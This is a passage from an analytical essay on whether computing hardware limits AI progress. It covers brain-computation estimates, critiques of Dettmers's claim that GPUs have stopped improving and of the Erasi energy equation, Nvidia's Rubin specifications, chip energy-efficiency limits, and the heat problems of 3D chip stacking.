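A machine that does the brain's tasks equally well can need far less computing than a simulation that reproduces the brain's mechanism. Byrnes gives the example of neural circuits that produce a steady rhythm. Some are so complicated that they have baffled neuroscientists for generations, but a programmer can produce a steady rhythm with one line of code that calculates a sine wave. Carlsmith's counting method is a compromise between simulating the mechanism and matching its performance, because it ignores anything inside a neuron that doesn't affect the signals the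 neuron sends to other cells.

The same kind of counting can be badly misleading when applied to a computer. An H100 chip has about 80,000 transistors for every arithmetic operation it performs per clock cycle, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). A scientist who didn't know what the chip was for and counted one operation per transistor per cycle would overestimate its useful arithmetic about 80,000-fold, even with this very crude model of a transistor.

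High estimates rest mainly on a 2021 experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained neural networks to predict when a single cortical neuron would fire. Accurate prediction took five to eight layers and about 1,000 artificial neurons. According to Carlsmith, models that need this much computing could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The experiment shows that a biological neuron is much more complicated than an artificial one. But there may be ways to predict a neuron's behaviour that need less computing than a large network, and the brain may not depend on every detail of when each neuron fires. Accurately imitating one artificial neuron may also take many biological neurons. If it took 1,000, nobody would conclude that the artificial neuron was more powerful.

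Simulations can also fail when computing is plentiful. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have mapped the connections between them. By 2023 the OpenWorm project had spent more than a decade trying to simulate the animal, but according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders its simulated worms still couldn't crawl or eat. Even at Dettmers's rate per neuron, the worm's nervous system would need only about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1% of what one H100 provides. The project lacked knowledge about how the neurons work.

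### One chip or a million

An H100 chip performs at most about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, using low-precision numbers and skipping zeros. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume it does about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, a figure they call optimistic. They estimate that each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and would cost $2.50 an hour to rent on a large scale.

| | If a mind needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | If a mind needs 10²¹ FLOP/s |
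|---|---|---|
| H100s required | 1 | 1 million |
| Power | 1.4 kilowatts | 1.4 gigawatts |
| Rent | $2.50 an hour | $2.5 million an hour |
| Minds that a 1,037-megawatt data centre could run | about 740,000 | about 0.7 |

The last row uses the capacity of Amazon's New Carlisle site and assumes it contains only H100s. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a site of that size could probably supply 10²¹ FLOP/s today. In raw arithmetic, one data centre can therefore already roughly meet the requirement that Dettmers expected to hold machines back for the rest of the century.

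A computer's raw arithmetic speed overstates what it can do in practice, as Dettmers warned. The usual ranking of supercomputers relies on LINPACK, a test of large matrix calculations that need relatively little communication between processors, but many real programs spend much of their time waiting for data. Dettmers therefore used scores from a more demanding test, and thought even these greatly overstated the speed available for AI.

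Memory is another constraint. Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the full version of his report, explains that his figures assume enough memory and fast enough data movement to keep the processors busy. He mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had nowhere to store the 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths in his brain simulation, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

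An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each synapse in a human brain would fill the memory of between 1,250 and 12,500 H100s, even if a single one could do all the arithmetic. But many copies of one mind could share the same stored numbers, just as many users share one language model today. Memory would therefore make the first mind very expensive but add much less to the cost of each copy.

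### An energy estimate for superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2020), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, tried to estimate what superintelligence would need. The paper is a preprint, revised in 2023, that has not been through peer review. Its central formula is the "Erasi equation", named after "Energy Requirement for Artificial SuperIntelligence":

*E*(superintelligence) = *E*(brain) × *f* × *G* × *s*

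*E*(brain) is the power a human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts. The factor *f* is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same thinking, and they set it at 2.7 × 10¹⁴. *G* is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine has to exceed. They chose 8 million, assuming that 1% of humanity spends 10% of its time planning and coordinating. The last term, *s*, is the margin by which the machine has to exceed that combined intelligence. They set it at 3 because a human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's.

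The result is 7.8 × 10²² watts, about 65 billion times the generating capacity of the United States. A more optimistic version, in which the machine has to beat only one person and *f* is a thousand times smaller, gives about 10¹³ watts, or eight times US capacity. Stiefel and Coggan conclude that superintelligence is highly unlikely in the foreseeable future with present types of computer, though they don't consider it impossible in principle.

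The value of *f* comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a mouse brain in great biological detail. One simulation of 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to cover one second of brain activity. Stiefel and Coggan scaled that power up to a human brain, divided it by the power a real one uses, and multiplied the result by the slowdown.

Both steps seem to contain mistakes. Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, so the slowdown is about 3 × 10⁴, but they used 3 × 10⁵. The scaled-up power of 2.7 gigawatts is 2.25 × 10⁸ times 12 watts, but they used 9 × 10⁸. Correcting both makes *f* about 40 times smaller. The main result remains absurdly large, but the optimistic result falls from eight times US generating capacity to about a fifth of it.

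A more basic problem is that *f* measures how much more power a machine needs than a brain to simulate that brain in detail. Stiefel and Coggan accept that a machine wouldn't have to copy the brain's structure, but insist that it would have to do the same amount of computation. If Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, a 1.4-kilowatt H100 can do the work of a 12-watt brain, and *f* is about 120. With their 8 million people and threefold margin, the equation gives 34 gigawatts, which is less than the world's data centres used on average in 2025. With 10²¹ FLOP/s per brain, it gives 34 million gigawatts. The equation adds almost nothing to the argument about hardware, because its answer depends so heavily on the estimate of how much computation a brain does.

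### What an hour of machine work would cost

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expressed the computing requirement as a price. They estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. They got this number by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps, including inventing the algorithms (60%), building cheap robots (60%) and avoiding disruption by war (70%). For the two hardware steps, they gave a 16% chance that the computing needed to replace one person would cost less than $25 an hour, and a 46% chance that industry would then build enough chips and power plants.

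The 16% figure starts from an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. This estimate is higher than the usual figure of 10¹⁵ by a factor of about a thousand because of Beniaguev's experiment, and by about another hundred because neurons process information even when they don't fire. The second adjustment looks wrong as a criticism of Carlsmith, who separately counts the computation that determines whether each neuron fires.

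At $2.50 an hour for an H100, their estimate implies a cost of $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, at least 10,000 times too high. They wanted a 100,000-fold improvement, to leave room for training and robots. Based on recent chip generations, they expected computing per dollar to improve about 27% a year, or 38-fold over fifteen years. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from AI that needs a thousandth of the brain's computing or less. They didn't know whether such AI was possible, and gave an 80% chance that the requirement is between one ten-thousandth of the brain's computing and ten thousand times the brain's computing.

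Electricity was an even greater concern. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, it would cost about $100,000 an hour for each artificial worker. A hundred million such workers would use around 10¹⁷ watts, comparable to all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Whether chip makers could supply enough hardware also depends on how much computing a mind needs. They cut chips from silicon discs called wafers. Supplying 100,000 extra wafers for AI would be easy, but supplying a billion would be nearly impossible.

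It's too early to judge a forecast about 2043, but some of its assumptions now look pessimistic. At the rate Genewein and colleagues give, computing per dollar would improve roughly 440-fold over fifteen years instead of 38-fold. The 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could run 20 million minds at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, but only 20 at 10²¹. The most direct check is Redwood Research's figure of about 3% of human cost. It suggests that AI has already met the cost target for some work, though reliability, judgement and robotics remain unsolved.

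The two hardware steps account for only part of the low 0.4% estimate. Someone who considered both certain and accepted the other eight probabilities would still get only 5.4%, so the paper is weak support for the claim that hardware will stop AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders even say that if AI does reach human cost by 2043, they are 99% sure it will be because it needs far less computing than a brain.

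### What current models show

Some kinds of thinking clearly need less computing than Dettmers attributed to the brain. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token and wrote 100 tokens a second would need 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a fifth of Carlsmith's central estimate. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so this is only an illustration. But even if GPT-6 Astra needed a hundred times as much, it would be solving research-level mathematics problems with a fifty-thousandth of the computing in Dettmers's estimate, and without dendrites, chemical signals or changes in gene activity.

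Dettmers faced a similar challenge in 2015, when neural networks had begun to beat people at naming objects in photographs. He replied that naming things is a small part of seeing. Someone who doesn't know what a plant is called can still look at it and judge how much water and sun it needs. One could likewise say today that solving mathematics problems with checkable answers is only a small part of thinking. A machine that matched people at everything might need much more computing than one that excels at a few things, and we can't estimate how much more from present models.

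Having as much computing as a brain also doesn't guarantee a mind. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. xAI used roughly 500 times as many to train Grok 4, yet even newer models have worse judgement than people. Either 10¹⁵ is too low, or current training methods use operations much less efficiently than a growing brain does, perhaps because evolution gives the brain a head start. If the brain performs 10²¹ FLOP/s instead, it performs about 10³⁰ operations in those 30 years, five times as many as in the training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

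## Judging whether chips can keep improving

Almost every estimate of when a large amount of computing will become affordable assumes that chips will keep getting better. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argued that graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI computing, "will no longer improve meaningfully".

Dettmers starts from the fact that a computer has to move numbers to where it does arithmetic on them. Smaller transistors make the arithmetic much more efficient but do far less for the movement, so movement takes up a growing share of the resources a computation uses. He argues that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018 for this reason, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once and have now nearly used up. He also holds that steady progress in AI needs exponentially growing resources, which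 better GPUs used to supply. Developers now have to pay for that growth themselves, which he thinks leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

Dettmers counts physical work as part of AGI, and part of his case against achieving AGI concerns the cost of collecting data for robots. His argument about chips doesn't depend on that definition.

### Why moving data costs so much

A processor keeps the numbers it will soon need in caches, which are small memories on the chip. Most processors have three levels of cache, L1, L2 and L3, and each is larger and slower than the one before. Dettmers points out that all three use the same technology and differ mainly in how far signals must travel. Memory cells lie on a flat surface, so a cache with four times as many cells is about twice as wide, and a signal from its far edge has to travel about twice as far.

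Doubling the length of a plain wire quadruples its delay. The delay is proportional to the wire's resistance times its capacitance, and both double when the length doubles. Capacitance is the amount of charge needed to raise the wire's voltage by a given amount. Designers can place amplifiers along the wire so that doubling its length only roughly doubles the delay, but the amplifiers take up space and use power.

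Shrinking a chip's parts helps transistors more than wires. A smaller transistor needs less energy to switch, but the capacitance of a centimetre of wire has barely changed. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that it stayed at about 2 picofarads in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Making wires thinner doesn't solve this, because their resistance rises by more than their capacitance falls.

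Ho and colleagues also list how much energy chip operations typically use. One operation on 16-bit numbers takes about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while fetching a single bit from the main memory outside the processor takes about 5,000. Fetching a whole 16-bit number takes about 500 times as much energy as using it once, so a chip works efficiently only if it uses each number many times after fetching it.

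Language models make this difficult when they answer questions. To write one token, a model uses each active parameter for about two operations. If parameters take up 4 bits each, every byte from memory supports only four operations per user. Rubin, the newest GPU from Nvidia, can perform 3.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers but can read only 1.92 × 10¹³ bytes a second from its memory. With one user, it could perform at most

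4 × 1.92 × 10¹³ ≈ 7.7 × 10¹³ operations a second,

which is about 0.2% of its capacity. It would have to serve about 460 users at once, using each parameter for all of them, to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Even that is optimistic, because for each user the chip also has to load stored results from the earlier part of the conversation, as Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, explain.

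Dettmers is right that extra arithmetic is useless if memory can't keep up. He says that it would be easy to build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second, but that nobody could supply it with data. Memory gets faster too, though, so this limit doesn't necessarily mean that chips have stopped improving.

### Savings that work only once

The features Dettmers lists are 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves blocks of data without occupying the rest of the processor, 8-bit numbers, and 4-bit numbers.

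Halving the number of bits in each number halves the data to store and move. It reduces the circuitry for multiplication even more, because multiplying two numbers digit by digit, as people do on paper, takes work proportional to the square of the number of digits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors, while one for 16-bit numbers needs about 4,800. Neural networks can use short numbers because small rounding errors in many parameters tend to cancel out.

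Designers can't keep halving the number of bits used for each number for long. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256 and four bits 16. Going from four bits to one would cut data movement by at most another factor of four, and rounding errors would make the model worse long before that. A developer would then need a larger model to compensate. Dettmers has studied this trade-off and expects any further change of format to reduce either memory use or computation while increasing the other.

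Tensor cores are circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers, so the chip can use each number several times after fetching it. High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and has many more connections to it than ordinary memory does. A chip can adopt each only once, but designers can still widen the tensor cores and speed up the memory, so Dettmers is too strict in classing them as one-off features.

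His dates are also imprecise. Nvidia's P100 had fast 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and its V100 added tensor cores in 2017. These three of the six features arrived before the supposed peak in 2018, so their first adoption can't explain gains made since then.

### Fu's reply

A week after Dettmers's essay, the computer scientist Dan Fu replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Fu teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and is a vice president at Together AI, which sells AI computing, so he has a commercial interest in the question. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic, and inference often uses less than 10%. Fu thinks better software and training with 4-bit numbers could recover much of the rest. He also points out that the models of 2025 were trained on older chips,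 so they don't show what the newest hardware can do.

Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain, and raising it to a more realistic 50% would give a 2.5-fold gain. Even the fivefold gain equals only about one year's growth in the compute of the largest training runs, and it would happen only once. It would postpone the limit that Dettmers describes without removing it.

The inference figure is less encouraging than it looks. Arithmetic circuits are mostly idle during inference because they are waiting for memory, which is the problem Dettmers describes. Software can help by serving more users at once, but each user then usually waits longer for an answer. Patel and colleagues found that one setup of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, hadn't improved in four months because it was already close to its theoretical peak for the model they tested, which can happen even when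 most of a chip's arithmetic capacity is unused.

Software can still greatly increase the output of new chips. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* describes a case in which programmers raised the output of an AMD chip 110-fold in 26 days without changing the hardware. But their first version produced only 20 tokens a second per chip, and most of the gain came from fixing software that had barely used the chip. The case is therefore weak evidence of how much programmers could improve a mature system.

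Connecting chips better also brings large gains. Patel and colleagues tested Nvidia's GB300 rack, which joins 72 GPUs with fast links. It performed up to 65 times as well as H100s when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times as well when the GB300 used 4-bit numbers. Each of its chips is rated for only about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100. The rack's advantage depends on how fast each user wants an answer. At 60 tokens a second per user, each GPU in the similar GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a GPU of the same generation in an eight-chip server, but at 130 tokens a second the rack had almost no advantage.

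Dettmers accepts that rack-level improvements matter, but expects them to run out in 2026 or 2027. Fu's reply gives good reasons to doubt that scaling has only a year or two left, but it doesn't show that the chips themselves can keep improving. Turck (2026) interviewed both men in *The End of GPU Scaling?* and found that they agreed much more about the usefulness of current AI. Dettmers advised using AI agents to avoid being left behind.

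### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI measured price-performance by adding up the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter and dividing the total by what buyers spent, adjusted for inflation. It defined performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long gets the same score.

By this measure, price-performance improved by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Anyone who looked at the data in early 2024 could reasonably have thought that progress had stalled.

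The 49% comes partly from shorter numbers. The GB300, a later Blackwell chip, does 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than the GB200 but no more 16-bit arithmetic, and Epoch AI's measure counts this as a 50% improvement. A fairer test of Dettmers's claim is to compare the GB200, which went on sale in late 2024, with the A100 from 2020. Both have 16-bit tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory, and the GB200 gets the same score whether its 16-bit or 4-bit operations are counted. On a scale where the H100 scores 1, Epoch AI gives the A100 about 0.65 and the GB200 1.76. A dollar therefore bought about 2.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic after four and a half years, an improvement of about 25% a year.

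Performance at 32 bits, where shorter numbers can't help, also kept improving. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) publishes Epoch AI's figures for this, and a chart by Ponce shows the best GPU rising from about 500 million operations a second per dollar in 2008 to over 50 billion in 2022. The steepest part comes after 2017, when Dettmers says the improvement ended. These are theoretical speeds, however, and can overstate how much gaming cards improve in use. Nvidia's RTX 3080 had about three times the 32-bit speed of the RTX 2080 but ran games only about 1.65 times as fast.

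Dettmers is right that much of the growth in chip speed came from special features. Epoch AI finds that raw operations per second per chip have grown about 20% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts the growth in 16-bit performance at 36% a year. Extrapolating from the fastest advertised speed at each date will overestimate future growth, because those speeds also include the gains from moving from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then to 4-bit.

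Profit margins affect price-performance too. Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, according to Epoch AI's figures. But the TPU's cost is what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's large profit. If competition forced Nvidia to cut its prices, computing would get cheaper without any improvement in chips, though this saving would also run out.

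### Nvidia's newest chip

In August 2026, Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin, which combines the Rubin GPU with a new central processor called Vera. Its advertised fivefold gain over the GB200 is much smaller in a like-for-like comparison. The figures below come from Nvidia's specifications and from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Some of the GB200 values are calculated from the ratios that *Vera Rubin* reports.

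| | GB200 | Rubin | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 times |
| 8-bit operations per second | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 times |
| 4-bit operations per second | 10 × 10¹⁵ | 35 × 10¹⁵ | 3.5 times |
| 4-bit operations per second, as advertised | 10 × 10¹⁵ | 50 × 10¹⁵ | 5 times |
| Data read from memory per second | 8 terabytes | 19.2 terabytes | 2.4 times |
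| Transistors | 210 billion | 336 billion | 1.6 times |
| Maximum power | 1,000 to 1,400 watts | 2,300 watts | 1.6 to 2.3 times |

The advertised speed of 50 × 10¹⁵ includes multiplications by zero that the chip detects and skips. The real speed depends on how many zeros the data contain, and Chu and colleagues report that many engineers doubt the feature will work well. Without this feature, the gain is 3.5 times, the product of 1.4 from having more processing units, 1.25 from running them faster, and 2 from widening the tensor cores, which Nvidia did only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

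At 16 bits, performance rose only as much as the number of transistors. This fits Dettmers's view that most gains now come from special features. But the H100 already handled 8-bit numbers in 2022, so Rubin's 3.5-fold gain at 8 bits doesn't come from a new format. Memory also improved faster than 16-bit arithmetic, which is the opposite of what his argument implies. Nvidia originally planned for memory bandwidth of only 13 terabytes a second and raised the target to 22, but its suppliers struggled to make memory that fast, and the final figure is 19.2.

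Energy efficiency is better evidence for Dettmers's view. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that 16-bit operations per joule had doubled every two years, reaching 1.4 × 10¹² with the H100. Rubin at full power performs about 1.7 × 10¹², which is no better than Blackwell and an improvement of only about 5% a year over the H100. At 8 bits, Rubin performs about 2.7 times as many operations per joule as the H100, an improvement of 28% a year. Because Nvidia chose to use its extra circuitry for shorter numbers, the 16-bit figure understates progress and the 8-bit figure overstates it. The underlying rate is probably somewhere between the two.

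This matters because demand for compute has grown faster than efficiency has improved, as Epoch AI's *AI energy use* notes. The earlier estimate that AI chips could need more than 200 gigawatts by the end of 2030 assumed that efficiency improves 34% a year. If efficiency improved only 5% a year, the chips would need about 760 gigawatts, far more than all US power plants combined generate on average, so growth in computing would have to slow well before then.

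Nvidia has responded by concentrating on whole data centres. At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, according to ServeTheHome, it presented tokens per watt as more important than raw arithmetic and gave Rubin's performance for a 100-megawatt site. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubins at such a site, or 2,500 watts per chip including cooling and networking. Epoch AI's equivalent figure for the H100 is 1,700 watts, of which the chip itself uses only 700. Cutting the power used by everything besides the chips is a real gain, but a Rubin itself uses 2,300 watts, which leaves only about 200 watts per chip to cut.

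### How much efficiency is left

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could ever become. A chip uses energy mainly when transistors switch and when they charge the wires connected to them, so the energy for one operation is

*E* = *QN* + *CLNV*²

*Q* is the heat from one switch, *N* is the number of transistors that switch, and *V* is the voltage. Each switching transistor charges one wire, where *C* is the wire's capacitance per metre and *L* is its average length. Each quantity was assigned a range that future chips might achieve.

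| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Heat from one switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| Capacitance per metre of wire | from a tenth of today's value to today's value |
| Average wire length | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest value for heat comes from the Landauer limit plus a margin for reliability. The lowest number of switches comes from the simplest known multiplying circuit, in which about a tenth of the 300 transistors switch during each operation. Ho and colleagues then drew random combinations from these ranges and calculated *E* for each.

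The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times better than the H100 after adjusting for the H100's longer numbers. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency improved 40% a year from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038. Measured at 16 bits, Rubin is only slightly more efficient than the H100 and could still improve about 170-fold.

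The estimate does not cover how fast chips will approach the limit. It includes an average wire length of 12.5 nanometres, which would need transistors only 2.5 nanometres wide. The industry's own 2022 roadmap projects much less shrinking. A "3-nanometre" process actually spaces its transistor gates 48 nanometres apart, and the roadmap puts this spacing at 38 nanometres in 2037. If other dimensions shrank in proportion, a chip of the same area would hold only 1.6 times as many transistors. Most further growth in density would have to come from stacking transistors in layers.

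The calculation also covers only the short wires inside arithmetic circuits, not memory access, which uses hundreds of times more energy than an operation. A 200-fold improvement in arithmetic efficiency would do little for a chip that spends most of its energy fetching data. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues excluded optical connections, chips that compute inside their memory, and circuits that recover the energy from each switch. The figure is therefore a rough ceiling only for today's kind of chip.

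Energy also limits how cheap computing can get. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $3,000. Even if chips became free, computing would get only 11 times cheaper unless they also used less energy. With free chips and the 200-fold gain in efficiency, the total cost could fall about 2,300-fold at constant electricity prices. That would take 35 years if computing per dollar grew 25% a year.

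### The predictions so far

Dettmers's claim that price-performance peaked in 2018 is wrong, though growth of 25% a year at equal precision is much slower than Nvidia's advertising suggests. His prediction that rack-level gains will end in 2026 or 2027 can't be judged yet. Nvidia projects that Rubin racks will cut the cost of a token to a tenth of the GB200's. Even if independent tests found only a threefold reduction, that would show that rack-level gains hadn't ended with Blackwell.

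Dettmers gave scaling one or two more years, until December 2026 or December 2027. So far there has been no visible slowdown in AI spending or test results. Epoch AI expects the largest data centre to grow little until the second half of 2027, so scaling might pause when he predicted, but for a different reason. If companies are waiting for buildings and power connections, growth should recover once those are ready. A lasting slowdown would be better evidence for his view, especially if new chips also stopped offering more 8-bit arithmetic per dollar.

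Even if chips stopped improving, his conclusion wouldn't follow. He says better GPUs used to cancel out the exponential cost of scaling, so developers paid roughly linear costs for linear progress. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so costs were already rising exponentially. The compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and price-performance growth of 49% a year accounts for only a quarter of that on a logarithmic scale. Without the growth in price-performance, compute would still grow about 3.4-fold a year for as long as developers could keep raising their spending.

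Chips matter more once spending levels off. The table shows how long it would then take to close a millionfold gap in effective computing, depending on how fast chips and algorithms improve.

| Yearly improvement in computing per dollar | If algorithms improve 3 times a year | If algorithms improve 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 years | 17 years |
| 25% | 10 years | 22 years |
| None | 13 years | 34 years |

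A complete halt in chip progress would delay superintelligence by only about three years if algorithms keep improving quickly, but it would double the wait if algorithmic progress slows.

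## Judging whether brain-like density is needed

Even if chips keep improving, their flat structure might not support great intelligence. A brain is a solid mass of wiring in which each neuron connects directly to thousands of others, whereas a processor is a thin sheet in which each transistor connects directly to only a few. Great intelligence may need a network as dense as the brain's, and building one from semiconductors may be impossible because a solid block of working transistors would be too hard to make or would overheat. In that case, buying more flat chips wouldn't help, because the parts would be too far apart to work as one mind.

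Heat makes dense chips hard to build, but the claim that intelligence needs them is much weaker, because one fast wire can carry as much information as a great many slow ones.

### A brain and a chip side by side

The table compares a human brain with an H100. The brain's weight and number of neurons come from Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, and the signal speeds from *Brain Efficiency*, an online essay by Jacob Cannell.

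| | Human brain | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | about 1,300 cm³ (1.4 kg) | about 0.6 cm³ of silicon |
| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts |
| Power per cubic centimetre | 0.015 watts | about 1,100 watts |
| Elements | 86 billion neurons | 80 billion transistors |
| Direct connections per element | 1,000 to 12,000 | a few |
| Wiring | in all directions, throughout the volume | 10 to 20 flat layers above one layer of transistors |
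| Signal speed | up to 100 metres a second | up to about half the speed of light |

A transistor is far simpler than a neuron, so the differences in heat and connections matter more than the similar numbers of elements. An H100 chip releases about 70,000 times as much heat per cubic centimetre as the brain, so engineers can't simply fill a skull-sized volume with H100s.

Chips can already store information more densely than the brain. A cubic millimetre of brain contains roughly 100 million to a billion synapses, and Cannell estimates that each stores about 5 bits, for a total of 0.5 to 5 billion bits. The flash memory in a phone holds more than 10 billion bits per square millimetre. But a flash chip can read only a tiny fraction of its cells at any moment, while every synapse stores a number and calculates with it in the same place.

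### Signal distance and heat

*Dendrocentric learning for synthetic intelligence* (2022), by the Stanford engineer Kwabena Boahen, explains why engineers want to build chips upwards and why they struggle to. Adding more circuits that perform multiplication to a flat chip brings diminishing returns because signals have to travel farther. A square of *N* circuits is √*N* circuits wide, while a cube of *N* circuits is only ∛*N* wide. A million circuits would therefore measure 1,000 across in a square and 100 across in a cube. Increasing *N* a hundredfold makes the square ten times wider but the cube only 4.6 times wider. Longer wires also use more energy, as Stanford HAI's *Brains could help solve fundamental problem computer engineering* explains, so sending a signal across a large flat chip takes more energy.

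Stacking shortens the wires but leaves less surface for cooling. The number of components in a cube of width *d* grows as *d*³, while its surface grows as *d*². If every component gives off the same heat, then

heat per unit of surface ∝ *d*³/*d*² = *d*,

so a cube ten times as wide has to push ten times as much heat through each square centimetre.

A stack that grows only upwards has the same problem. An H100 gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre. If engineers stacked 100 such layers and cooled only the top, 8,600 watts would have to leave through each square centimetre of the top, more than the same area of the Sun's surface emits.

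The inside of the stack would also be hotter than the top. If each of *n* layers produces heat *q* per unit of area, has thickness *t* and conducts heat with conductivity *k*, the difference in temperature between bottom and top is about

Δ*T* = *q* *n*² *t* / (2*k*).

If each layer were 10 micrometres thick and conducted heat as well as pure silicon, the temperature would vary by about 3°C across a stack of ten H100-like layers and by about 290°C across a stack of 100. The differences would be larger with real layers, because the insulation between their wires conducts heat badly.

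The formula suggests that engineers can keep the stack cool by reducing the heat from each layer or by running coolant between the layers so that the heat doesn't have to cross the whole stack. If each of the 100 layers were 1% as active, the stack would give off no more heat than a single H100. Brains work a bit like this, since an average neuron fires at most about once a second although it could fire hundreds of times.

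Boahen's proposal also reduces activity. In today's neural networks, a unit multiplies each input by a precise weight and adds up the results, so nearly every unit takes part in every calculation. His units would instead imitate a dendrite, responding only when pulses reach a short stretch of it in the right order. A few pulses could then carry a lot of information. Five inputs can be chosen from 100 and put in order in about 9 billion ways, so five pulses would carry 33 bits in an ideal code. According to Grey Matters' *Brains may hold the secret to efficient computing*, this sparse signalling is meant to make energy use grow only in proportion to the number of units.

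Proportional growth would be a big improvement, but very large stacks would still need even sparser signals or internal cooling. Heat would grow with volume, which increases faster than surface area, so a cube with a million times as many units would give off 100 times as much heat per square centimetre.

Boahen suggested that such a system could run on watts in a smartphone instead of megawatts in a data centre. His evidence was a computer model of a dendrite and a design for a device to imitate one. A year later, according to StatNano (2023), Stanford researchers and the chip maker GlobalFoundries proposed a modified transistor that switches on only if microsecond-long pulses arrive in the right order. That is progress on the component, but it doesn't show that a large network of them could learn language or mathematics as well as today's models do.

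Boahen also overstated how quickly flat chips would fall behind. According to his abstract, reprinted in Stanford Bioengineering's *Kwabena Boahen Publishes Article on Synthetic Intelligence in Nature*, AI doubles its multiplications every two months, while chip makers take two years to double the number of multipliers on a chip. Doubling every two months is 64-fold growth a year, but the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and developers have achieved much of that by buying more chips.

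### What engineers have stacked so far

Memory makers already stack cells and chips on a large scale. Some flash chips have more than 300 layers of cells, and heat is manageable because almost all the cells are idle at any moment. High-bandwidth memory can stack a dozen or more thin chips.

Connections between stacked chips have also become much denser. Hybrid bonding joins the copper contacts of two chips directly, without solder. Since 2022, AMD has sold processors with an extra layer of cache attached this way, with contacts about 9 micrometres apart, or some 12,000 per square millimetre. Researchers at imec, a Belgian chip research centre, have reduced the spacing to 0.4 micrometres, or about 6 million contacts per square millimetre. The corpus callosum, the main bundle of axons between the two halves of the brain, has roughly 300,000 axons per square millimetre. Engineers can therefore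 already connect two layers more densely than the brain's long-distance wiring, with connections that are millions of times faster, but they can't yet do this through hundreds of layers of active logic.

A more ambitious method builds each layer directly on the one below instead of joining finished chips. The upper layers must form at low temperatures to avoid damaging the circuits underneath. IEEE Spectrum's *First 3D nanotube and RRAM ICs come out of foundry* describes an early success in 2019, when Max Shulaker of MIT showed a wafer from a commercial factory with memory cells on top of carbon-nanotube transistors. This was a first step in manufacturing, with no claim that the chips outperformed ordinary ones.

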